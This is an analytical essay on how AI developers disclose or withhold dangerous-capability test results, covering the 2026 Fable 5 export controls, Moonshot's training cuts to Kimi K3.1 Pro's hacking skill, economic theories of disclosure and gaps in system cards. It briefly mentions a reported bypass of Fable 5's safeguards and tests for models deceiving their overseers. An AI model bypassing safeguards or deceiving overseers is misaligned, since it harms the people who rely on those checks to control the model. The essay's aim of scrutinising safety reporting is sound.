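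Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes rating such bypasses on four criteria: how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover them. The first depends on the model's capability. A bypass that exposes a weak model's hacking skill gives an attacker nothing new, but an equally broad bypass in the strongest model could be severe. A developer with a high capability score therefore needs a better safeguard score than its rivals to be in the same position.

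The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.

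Part of the burden fell on customers. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, and Fable 5 had already launched with an unusually wide safety margin, so it blocked many requests that were probably innocent. Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attacks, a condition it said carried "real costs". In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these protections by moving staff from other teams.

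Anthropic also took on new obligations. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement that Anthropic would no longer need an export licence. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and significant computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government, so not all of it was in exchange for getting the models back.

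On 22 June, while the order was still in force, OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym. Axios reported in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* that OpenAI met far less political resistance and that the reason was unclear. The White House did not answer Axios' questions. OpenAI received no such order, which suggests that a high score alone is not enough to provoke one.

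The two companies differed in other ways. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public. The difference in access can't be the whole explanation, because the order also covered Mythos 5, which was restricted too. There was also no comparable public report of anyone bypassing the safeguards on OpenAI's model. Axios mentioned reports that the order stemmed partly from personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which would have little to do with either model.

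The two models may also have differed in capability. CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, and officials may have had better evidence about more serious attacks. Public evidence was mixed even for the previous generation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe.

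The June events suggest that the government doesn't punish developers just for publishing high scores. Capability still mattered because it determined how seriously officials took a failed safeguard. Anthropic doesn't seem to have concluded that it should keep quiet about its models' capabilities. In the post announcing the end of the controls, it said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model".

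Similarly, in September OpenAI publicly gave Astra the highest cyber rating it had ever assigned, and released the model two days later.

### Lowering the score: Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep a dangerous skill in their models and control who used it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, couldn't rely on access controls because it publishes its models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer can't recall it. Moonshot's main option for making such a model less dangerous in the wrong hands is to make it less capable.

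Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and released as open weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. As training continued, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general data from a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

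Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the software's usual defences switched on. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

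Moonshot gave up about one-sixth of the gain from the extra training by making the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The extra training would have added 57.2 points without the cuts, but added 47.7 with them. The drop is large by another measure, since the model failed twice as many tasks after the cuts as before.

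AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming to avoid releasing open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That is a modest goal, because a model can be very dangerous without being the most dangerous available. By Moonshot's figures, the cuts took K3.1 Pro's score from above to below the 85.7% scored by V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Outsiders could not check those figures, because the test was Moonshot's own.

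It is difficult to tell how much the cuts hurt Moonshot commercially. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. That suggests a model can lose some hacking skill and still compete for programmers, but Moonshot would have to publish the uncut version's result to show that programming didn't suffer. The cuts probably did make the model less useful for defence. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, especially old, neglected systems, and a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is likely to be worse at confirming them.

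Moonshot may also have had its own government in mind. AsiaOne reports that in the week before the announcement, China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover flaws. Those rules would target the skill itself, whether or not anyone had bypassed a safeguard. But Moonshot must have changed its training well before the proposal appeared, so the proposal can't have prompted the decision unless the company had advance warning.

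Moonshot published both scores, even though the higher one, 90.5%, showed what its training methods could produce, and the lower one, 81.0%, was still high for a model that anyone could download. Publishing both also let it advertise strength and restraint.

AISI then tested the released model. In July it had assessed Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the leading models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, the first open-weight model to do so. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

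| Range | What the model faced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 runs; average of 20 steps out of 23 | Finished 2 of 10 runs; average of 19 steps |
| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 runs | Finished none; best run reached step 21 |
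| Zero Energy | A well-secured network with no planted way in | Finished none of 12 runs | Finished none of 12 runs |

There were too few runs for the small differences in Kimi's favour to be meaningful. The conditions were also easy, because no defenders were watching and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. A successful Kimi run cost about $42. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but used Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi never refused.

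Less than six months after the American government barred foreigners from Mythos 5, anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which attacked these networks about as well. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in offensive cyber skill. K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so Moonshot's cuts didn't visibly widen the usual gap.

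The cuts may still have had some effect. Moonshot had measured how well the model writes exploits, which AISI did not test separately this time. AISI's ranges test patience and planning across a whole network. Measuring how much the cuts weakened the model on those ranges would require running the uncut version on them too.

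## When does it pay a developer to keep a score to itself?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all published high hacking scores in 2026, even though a high score could bring them trouble as well as customers. These cases don't show how often developers withhold scores, because outsiders rarely learn about the withheld ones. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller gains by withholding facts about its product. Their starting point is that withholding usually doesn't help the seller.

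### Why silence usually fails

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, while buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. The seller may leave the box unlabelled but can't lie on the label, because buyers can count the apples afterwards.

Suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then gains by adding a label. Only boxes with 50 or fewer apples stay unlabelled, so buyers who realise this will pay for only about 25. Sellers with more than 25 then start labelling too, the average falls again, and this continues until only an empty box has no label. Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman's buyers conclude in one step that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller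 with even three apples would have said so.

Being vague doesn't help the seller either, for the same reason. Buyers will take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by saying seven. Grossman showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist, so it doesn't depend on competition.

If customers were the only readers of dangerous capability scores, they should assume that a developer without a published hacking score has a weak model, so every developer except the weakest should publish its score.

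Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may hide some but not misreport them. The result holds only if the buyer notices when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a sensible customer who sees nine benchmarks on a launch page would assume that the developer left out its less flattering results.

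Sellers in real markets often don't disclose everything. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI suppliers can highlight favourable benchmarks while saying less about limitations and safety risks.

### What stops the unravelling

One explanation, which Robert Verrecchia developed in 1983, is that disclosure costs something. The seller may have to pay for verification, or the information may provoke a competitor or regulator. Suppose labelling a box costs as much as 10 apples, and every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then stay silent. Buyers pay for 10 apples, the average among those sellers, when a box is unlabelled, so a seller with exactly 20 ends up with the value of 10 whether she labels her box or not.

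Sellers may also keep quiet because outsiders can't tell whether they have any information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts even when releasing them wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing. If 10% of apple sellers never count their apples, those who have counted fewer than about 24 will keep quiet. If half never count, the cutoff rises to about 41.

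Developers have a similar excuse, because outsiders often don't know which tests they have run. Even when outsiders know about a test, a developer can withhold a bad result and leave them unsure whether the test was inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces only good results, so buyers can't distinguish bad results from inconclusive ones.

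Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that both explanations are versions of one theory, in which each seller has a private cost of disclosure. In Verrecchia's version every seller has the same cost, while in Dye's the cost is either zero or infinite. They also correct the common claim that a disclosure cost always stops unravelling. If some products are disastrously bad, for example, silence can look so damaging that even sellers with fairly bad news disclose it despite the cost. They also found many earnings forecasts in which managers volunteered bad news, which the classic theories would rule out unless the cost varied from firm to firm.

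In the apple examples, the sellers with the worst boxes stay silent. A dangerous capability score is different because disclosing it mainly hurts the developers with the best results.

### Two audiences that want opposite news

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that nobody can check. One example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither audience would believe the firm in private, but a public statement may be credible because the firm has reasons both to overstate and to understate its profits.

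Their condition is simple when there are two possible states, such as a strong model and a weak one. Let vᵢ be what the speaker gains with the first audience by being honest in state i instead of lying, and let wᵢ be the same gain with the second audience. The speaker can be credible in public if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0. For a developer, being honest about a strong model must gain at least as much from customers as it loses through regulation, and overstating a weak model must lose at least as much through regulation as it gains in sales. A second audience can also make honesty impossible. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, which may be less honest when the candidate will read them.

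A speaker may also prefer to tell neither audience anything. In another of their examples, a boss knows which of two employees will be promoted but wants both to stay. If each thinks she has a good enough chance, the boss does best by keeping the decision secret.

Test scores are more like provable statements than unverifiable claims, at least when outsiders can check them. Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, found that when a speaker can prove its statements, there are cases in which it reveals everything to each audience in private but not to both in public. The reason is that customers on their own could take a developer's silence to mean that its model is weak, while a regulator on its own could take it to mean that the model is dangerous. If both observe the same public silence and reason in the same way, they can't reach opposite conclusions. Koessler found that when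 the speaker would reveal everything in private but not in public, it is always better off communicating in public.

*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that raises money while both investors and another party, such as a rival, watch. In this setting, strong and weak firms often choose the same financing contract in every reasonable outcome, so the contract does not reveal whether a firm is strong or weak. Earlier research had concentrated on cases where the two choose different financing and so reveal themselves.

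### A worked example

Suppose each developer's model scores 20, 50 or 80 on a hacking test, with equal probability. Each developer knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or stay silent. Customers pay g for every point they believe the model scored, and g is large when many buyers want the skill. A regulator imposes a burden K, made up of delays, restrictions and other regulatory trouble, on any developer whose model it believes scored 70 or more. K could also include lawsuits, since *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that reporting risks may increase a company's liability.

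If no developer publishes its score, customers and the regulator expect an average score of 50. Each developer earns 50g and avoids K. A developer with a score of 80 would earn 80g − K by publishing, so it publishes only if 80g − K > 50g, which means 30g > K. The table shows what happens when K is 40.

| Developer's score | Publishes, g = 2 | All stay silent, g = 2 | Publishes, g = 0.5 | All stay silent, g = 0.5 |
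|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 − 40 = 120 | 100 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 25 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 25 |

When g is 2, the top scorer publishes because it earns 120 by publishing and only 100 by staying silent. Customers then know that a silent developer scored either 20 or 50, so they expect an average of 35 and pay 70. The middle scorer can earn 100 by publishing, so it publishes too. Customers can now infer that any silent developer scored 20, and the result is full disclosure.

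When g is 0.5, the top scorer stays silent. It would do so even if customers assumed that a silent developer had scored 20, because it would still earn 10, whereas publishing would earn it nothing. The weakest developer also stays silent, because customers then overestimate its model. The middle scorer earns 25 either way, and its choice doesn't affect the others, because the silent developers' scores average 50 with or without it.

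The strongest and weakest developers therefore look the same to outsiders. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) finds a related pattern when the unwanted audience is a competitor instead of a regulator. In the model, an AI company with proof of a hazard can warn the public, but the warning may lead a rival to speed up its research. The most advanced companies have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often. Ding traces this kind of model to Alfred Wagenhofer, who in 1990 studied firms that inform investors while a rival decides whether to act against them.

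Between g = 2/3 and g = 4/3, either outcome can be stable. Suppose g is 1. If everyone is silent, the top scorer earns 50 by staying silent and only 40 by publishing. But if the others publish and customers assume that a silent developer scored 20, the top scorer earns 40 by publishing and 20 by staying silent. The outcome may therefore depend on custom. Theorists' rules for choosing between such outcomes don't settle the matter. The rule that Bertomeu and colleagues use would favour silence here, while the one Ding uses rules out complete silence in his own model.

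Developers could also benefit from agreeing to keep their scores private. Before learning its score, a developer would expect to earn 100 if everyone stayed silent at g = 2, but only about 87 under full disclosure. But any developer that then scored 80 would want to break the agreement.

The regulator in this example is rather trusting, because it treats a silent developer as average even though there is at least a one-in-three chance that the developer scored 80. If the regulator imposed K on anyone who stayed silent, developers with scores of 20 and 50 would publish them at g = 0.5 to avoid K. The regulator could then infer that any silent developer had scored 80.

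### Why a vague label can beat a number

Suppose developers may also make a true but imprecise statement, such as "our model scored at least 50". If both the middle and top scorers make this statement, everyone expects a score of 65, which is below the regulator's limit. At g = 2, each earns 130, which is more than the top scorer would earn by publishing 80 (120) or the middle scorer by publishing 50 (100).

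Grossman's buyers would object that "at least 50" must mean exactly 50. That argument worked for apples because a seller with a fuller box had no reason to be vague, but here the top scorer wants to avoid K. The label still depends on how customers interpret it, because if they read it as 50, the top scorer would earn only 100 from it and would publish its exact score instead. Farrell and Gibbons mention that a speaker making unprovable claims may likewise reveal one of three possible states and leave the other two indistinguishable.

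The top scorer prefers an exact score to the label only if 15g > K, or g is above about 2.67. With few buyers, a developer might not publish even a label. Suppose that publishing anything costs 10, to pay for checking results and removing sensitive details. When everyone else is silent, the label brings in an extra 15g, which doesn't cover that cost if g is below 2/3. So in this example, developers stay silent in small markets, publish vague labels in medium ones and publish exact scores in large ones. Near the boundaries between these cases, more than one outcome is possible, depending on what people expect.

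### Predictions about developers

The main prediction is that developers will publish rankings for dangerous skills that many customers want to buy, avoid rankings for skills that few want, and use vague labels for those in between. Exact scores and comparisons with named rivals should therefore be most common in cybersecurity and least common for skills useful mainly for biological weapons. Troubleshooting laboratory experiments may fall in the middle. The developer with the top score has the strongest reason to publish a comparison, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5-Cyber narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym.

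Another test is how silent developers' models perform when outsiders evaluate them. Some of these models should be very strong if silence protects companies from regulators, while most should be weak if customers are the only audience that matters.

Developers should also be more willing to advertise a high score once they have put in place the stronger protections that a high risk tier requires, because they then have less to lose by publishing it. OpenAI's launch of Astra fits this prediction, but it is only one case and could easily have another explanation.

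Dye's argument suggests that developers can more easily withhold a result when nobody knows they ran the test. If a company reported the same test for its previous model, readers are more likely to notice that the result is missing and wonder why.

These predictions would clearly fail if developers regularly published named rankings for hazardous biology, or if the leading developers refused to publish hacking scores that customers wanted. A lack of published biology scores would be weaker support for the theory, because a developer might also withhold them out of worry that the details would help an attacker.

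### What the example leaves out

Grossman assumed that buyers and sellers had no long-term relationship, to give sellers the strongest reason to hide bad quality. AI developers, however, release new models every few months and depend on returning customers. A developer caught hiding an important result may lose their trust, which makes disclosure more attractive. But customers can also learn a model's strengths by using it, so a developer may get paid for an 80-point model without publishing the score.

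Some developers may also publish because they believe people need to know. Ding includes a version of this motive, in which a warning helps defenders prevent an accident that would also harm the company. In the worked example, if the top scorer valued warning the public at more than 25, it would publish even at g = 0.5. Outsiders would see only the published score, so they couldn't easily tell this motive from a commercial one.

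Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's test in full, so customers and regulators may discount the scores that developers report for themselves.

Perhaps the example's most serious simplification is that the regulator imposes K based on its own beliefs. In practice, much of the cost begins when the developer itself learns the result. Keeping the result quiet might avoid attention, but SB 53 would still hold the developer to its own framework. The developer might therefore not run the test, or might put little effort into elicitation. The example can't capture this because every developer in it already knows its score.

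## Which dangerous capability results do developers leave out of their reports?

Some developers publish dozens of pages of dangerous capability results with each major model, while others publish none. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the kinds of test that nine developers had described in public documents about their flagship models by 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its index also includes experts' letter grades, which are partly a matter of opinion, but anyone can check whether a system card mentions a test.

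| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | Score published, but not as a risk test | No | No | No |
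| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

"Scheming" covers a model's ability or tendency to deceive the people who oversee it. "No" means that the public documents gave no details of such a test. The developer may still have run one and kept the result private.

More developers have started to publish their results. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that three of seven developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had published numerical results for both biology and hacking. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 in both areas, but gave no numbers. By November xAI had started to publish results, bringing the total to four of the eight developers the institute then covered. Meta began publishing results in 2026.

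In these tables, the same five developers report both hacking tests and tests related to biological weapons. That counts against one expectation from the worked example, that more developers would report hacking tests if they withheld results mainly for skills that few customers want to buy. They may still avoid ranking themselves on biology, but most of them have promised in their safety frameworks to test for it, so leaving out the results would be noticeable.

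Z.ai seems unlikely to be hiding a strong model from regulators, though the other three developers at the bottom of the table could in theory be doing so. Its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, about half of GPT-5.5's 81.8%. Z.ai published the score itself, presenting it to customers as an ordinary benchmark result with no assessment of risk.

Cost is a better explanation for the Chinese companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier AI risks, so Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no legal duty at home to pay for these tests. Probably few of their customers asked for the results, either. The explanation fits Mistral less well, because Mistral is French and EU law is stricter.

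Cost may also explain some of the gaps above. Google DeepMind tested manipulation in an experiment with human participants, which is slow and expensive, and tests of a model's ability to do AI research often need long runs on powerful hardware. Most of xAI's biology and hacking results come from public question sets, which are cheap to run.

### Models released without a system card

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute could find no system card for xAI's Grok 3, and that model's launch announcement reported no safety tests. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July. The file name of Grok 4's system card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

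Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI released the model without publishing the results, perhaps because it hadn't finished writing them up. The results were probably not remarkable, because the card for Grok 4.1, dated that November, describes that model's biology results as broadly similar to those of Grok 4 and other companies' models. Haste therefore explains the delay at least as well as concealment does.

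Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a first model card about three weeks later. Google first called the release experimental, then a "Preview". It promised one detailed technical report for each model family, to be published once the family was generally available. Google therefore decides when a report is due, because it decides when a model stops being a preview. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro in the meantime. Google did eventually report that the model had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, which a company trying to bury bad news would have left out.

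OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one. That is a reasonable argument about danger, because results for a weaker model add little if the developer has tested its strongest model properly. OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days later, with a card of more than 30 pages that it shared with o4-mini. But outsiders would normally use a system card to check which model is weaker at dangerous tasks, and without one for GPT-4.1 they have to trust OpenAI.

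California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new frontier model. A six-week delay like Grok 4's could now break the law. But the requirement covers only the assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, and the summaries can be short.

It is also not always obvious what counts as a new model. OpenAI sells more expensive "Pro" versions of some models, which take much longer to answer. In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, with a system card only for the first. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means "state of the art") that OpenAI had published no safety tests for what was probably the best model in the world at many risky tasks. OpenAI had done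 the same with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025.

They had noticed the missing result by accident. While testing another model, they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did surprisingly well, scoring 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. They looked for an official result to compare with theirs, but there wasn't one.

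A reader then replied that the Pro versions probably use the same weights as the Thinking versions, with extra software that runs several attempts at a problem and picks the best. Mahajan and the co-author accepted this correction to an important part of their complaint and edited the post. They also acknowledged that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025 and that others had already criticised it.

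OpenAI explained in the GPT-5 system card why it had not repeated its safety tests on the Pro setting. It wrote that Pro only added computing power to a model it had already tested, so the existing results were strong proxies. It made an exception for biology, because the model was near the High threshold there and the extra computing power might raise its score.

That exception is evidence against deliberate concealment. OpenAI tested the Pro setting in the one area where a higher score seemed most likely to change the model's tier, and a company with something to hide would have been most reluctant to test there. But OpenAI gave no such explanation for leaving out GPT-5.4 Pro. Money can't have been much of an obstacle for a company of its size if two outsiders could pay for one of the tests by mistake. Staff time just before a launch is a more plausible constraint.

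Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected when o3-pro came out that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. An attacker would use the whole system, including any software that improves the answers. Testing the whole system is feasible, since Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in its slower Deep Think mode. Deep Think did significantly worse at hacking than the ordinary mode. Extra computing power doesn't always make a model more dangerous, so OpenAI's untested Pro versions may or may not have been more capable than the cards suggested.

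The incentive explanation best fits one narrow detail. OpenAI's announcement gave results for GPT-5.4 Pro, the strongest system it offered, on several general benchmarks, including 89.3% on a test of web browsing. The dangerous capability scores OpenAI published were for a weaker system.

### Scores without the details needed to compare them

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about biological testing. They counted ten tests for Claude Opus 4, five for Gemini 2.5 Pro and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Meta mentioned tests of Llama 4 but gave almost no details, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on the subject.

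Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Their results are the easiest to compare between companies, because outsiders can often see sample questions and run the same test. But most of the public sets were already too easy to show differences between the best models. Private tests, such as Anthropic's trial of whether its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, might have shown differences, but developers rarely tried those tests on one another's models. Ho and Berg pointed out that outsiders could not tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

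The card didn't give the range of possible scores in the trial, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold for significant additional risk could be reached. Anthropic set that threshold at five times the baseline. Participants who had only the internet averaged 25%, so the threshold, taken literally, would be a score of 125%.

Ho and Berg thought some of this secrecy was probably justified because some details could help an attacker. But an attacker gains nothing useful from knowing the range of a score, so this can't be the whole explanation. They also noted that developers might have an incentive to underreport dangerous skills, or to test for them half-heartedly, to avoid the burdens that come with finding them. They presented this as a reason to trust outside testers more and gave no evidence that any particular company had done either.

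Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked every chemical or biological question set in the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a list of criteria called STREAM. The criteria include whether a report states the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the scores of human experts.

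Usually two of the three researchers scored each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. All three had helped write the criteria, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting.

Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. Each of the other 16 criteria was fully or partly met for at least one test, but no single test met nearly that many. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

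The differences are clearest in the Virology Capabilities Test, which all three companies used. Expert virologists average 22.1% on its troubleshooting questions, even in their own specialities.

| Report | How the model answered | Human expert scores | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Chose one correct answer | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Had to choose every correct answer | Yes | No |
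| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chose one correct answer | No | Yes |

Finding every correct answer is much harder than finding one, so a reader can't rank the three models by their scores. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

OpenAI's result depended heavily on the test's format. OpenAI used the easier format, in which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI may not have meant to hide this improvement. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, and the easier format gave o3 a higher, more alarming score.

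Google DeepMind's omission of human scores looks more suspicious. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers saw a modest improvement on six tests. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts faced a harder format than the model did, which exaggerates the model's lead. Several of the expert scores were already public, so Google could easily have included them. Leaving them out also made the model look less dangerous, which is what we would expect if the incentive explanation is right.

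Yet of the three, only Google included confidence intervals for this test, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published expert scores that made their models look more dangerous. If the companies had chosen details mainly to reduce alarm, their choices should have been more consistent. Much of the variation probably reflects different habits and a lack of shared standards.

Haste could also easily explain some omissions, such as a missing number of questions or an unlabelled error bar. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which introduced the criteria, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) noted that developers write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, often with several teams under time pressure.

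That explanation is weaker for the missing elicitation details, because the testers must already have known which tools and how many attempts they had given the model. These details can change a score substantially. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, and changed it to about 0.72 after allowing for several attempts at each task. Developers may keep their methods private because competitors could copy them or attackers could learn from them, and Reed and colleagues mention both reasons.

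McCaslin and colleagues proposed that developers show the full details of sensitive tests to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish that body's statement confirming that the testing was sound. This would protect sensitive information about as well as leaving it out of the report. If a developer kept refusing such an arrangement while citing security, that would be some evidence of another motive. The proposal appeared in August 2025, after all three reports, so it would be unfair to fault them for not following it.

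Reed and colleagues compared only three reports, all in one domain, and chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

### Why a result is supposed to mean that a model is safe

Critics' more basic complaint is that developers publish scores and a reassuring conclusion without explaining how they got from one to the other. The reports from spring 2025 contain several examples.

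OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, an ability that would put them in the High tier. It reported four biology tests of o3. It thought one was close to saturation, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still placed o3 below High, and readers couldn't tell what scores would have led it to rate the model High.

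Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making a weapon. It published scores only from multiple-choice tests, which can't show whether this conclusion is true. It may have based the conclusion on its experts' open-ended questioning of the model, but it gave no results from that work. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 lacked catastrophic hacking skills. For tests on one set of simulated networks, it said only that the model had generally done better than its predecessor.

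The lack of clear risk thresholds matters for rankings as well as for safety. If a company said in advance that a score of 70% on a given test would put a model in a higher tier, outsiders could see how close each model came and compare that company's caution with its rivals'. Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any of their individual biology tests. Anthropic gave some, though a few were hard to interpret.

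Of all the omissions in these reports, the missing thresholds fit the incentive explanation best. Writing down a threshold that a company already uses takes little time, and OpenAI had said it had internal "indicative thresholds". But if a company publishes a threshold and its next model crosses it, the company must either accept the delays and expense of a higher tier or explain publicly why the threshold was wrong.

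The omission may also be innocent, because the science of these tests is young and a panel of experts may reasonably want to weigh all the evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that developers publish an indicative set of results that would raise their estimate of the risk. Developers would be free to revise the set.

Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out the biology risks of Claude Opus 4, and switched on stronger protections as a precaution. Ho and Berg thought that this was largely justified, despite their doubts about the biology tests.

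By 2026 the other leading developers were also giving more of their reasoning in their reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 was High but not Critical in biology because it fell short of preset numerical thresholds on tests of laboratory and design work. In hacking, GPT-5.5 could not produce a complete working attack on well-protected real software without help. Readers may disagree with these reasons, but they can see from them what kind of result would have mattered.

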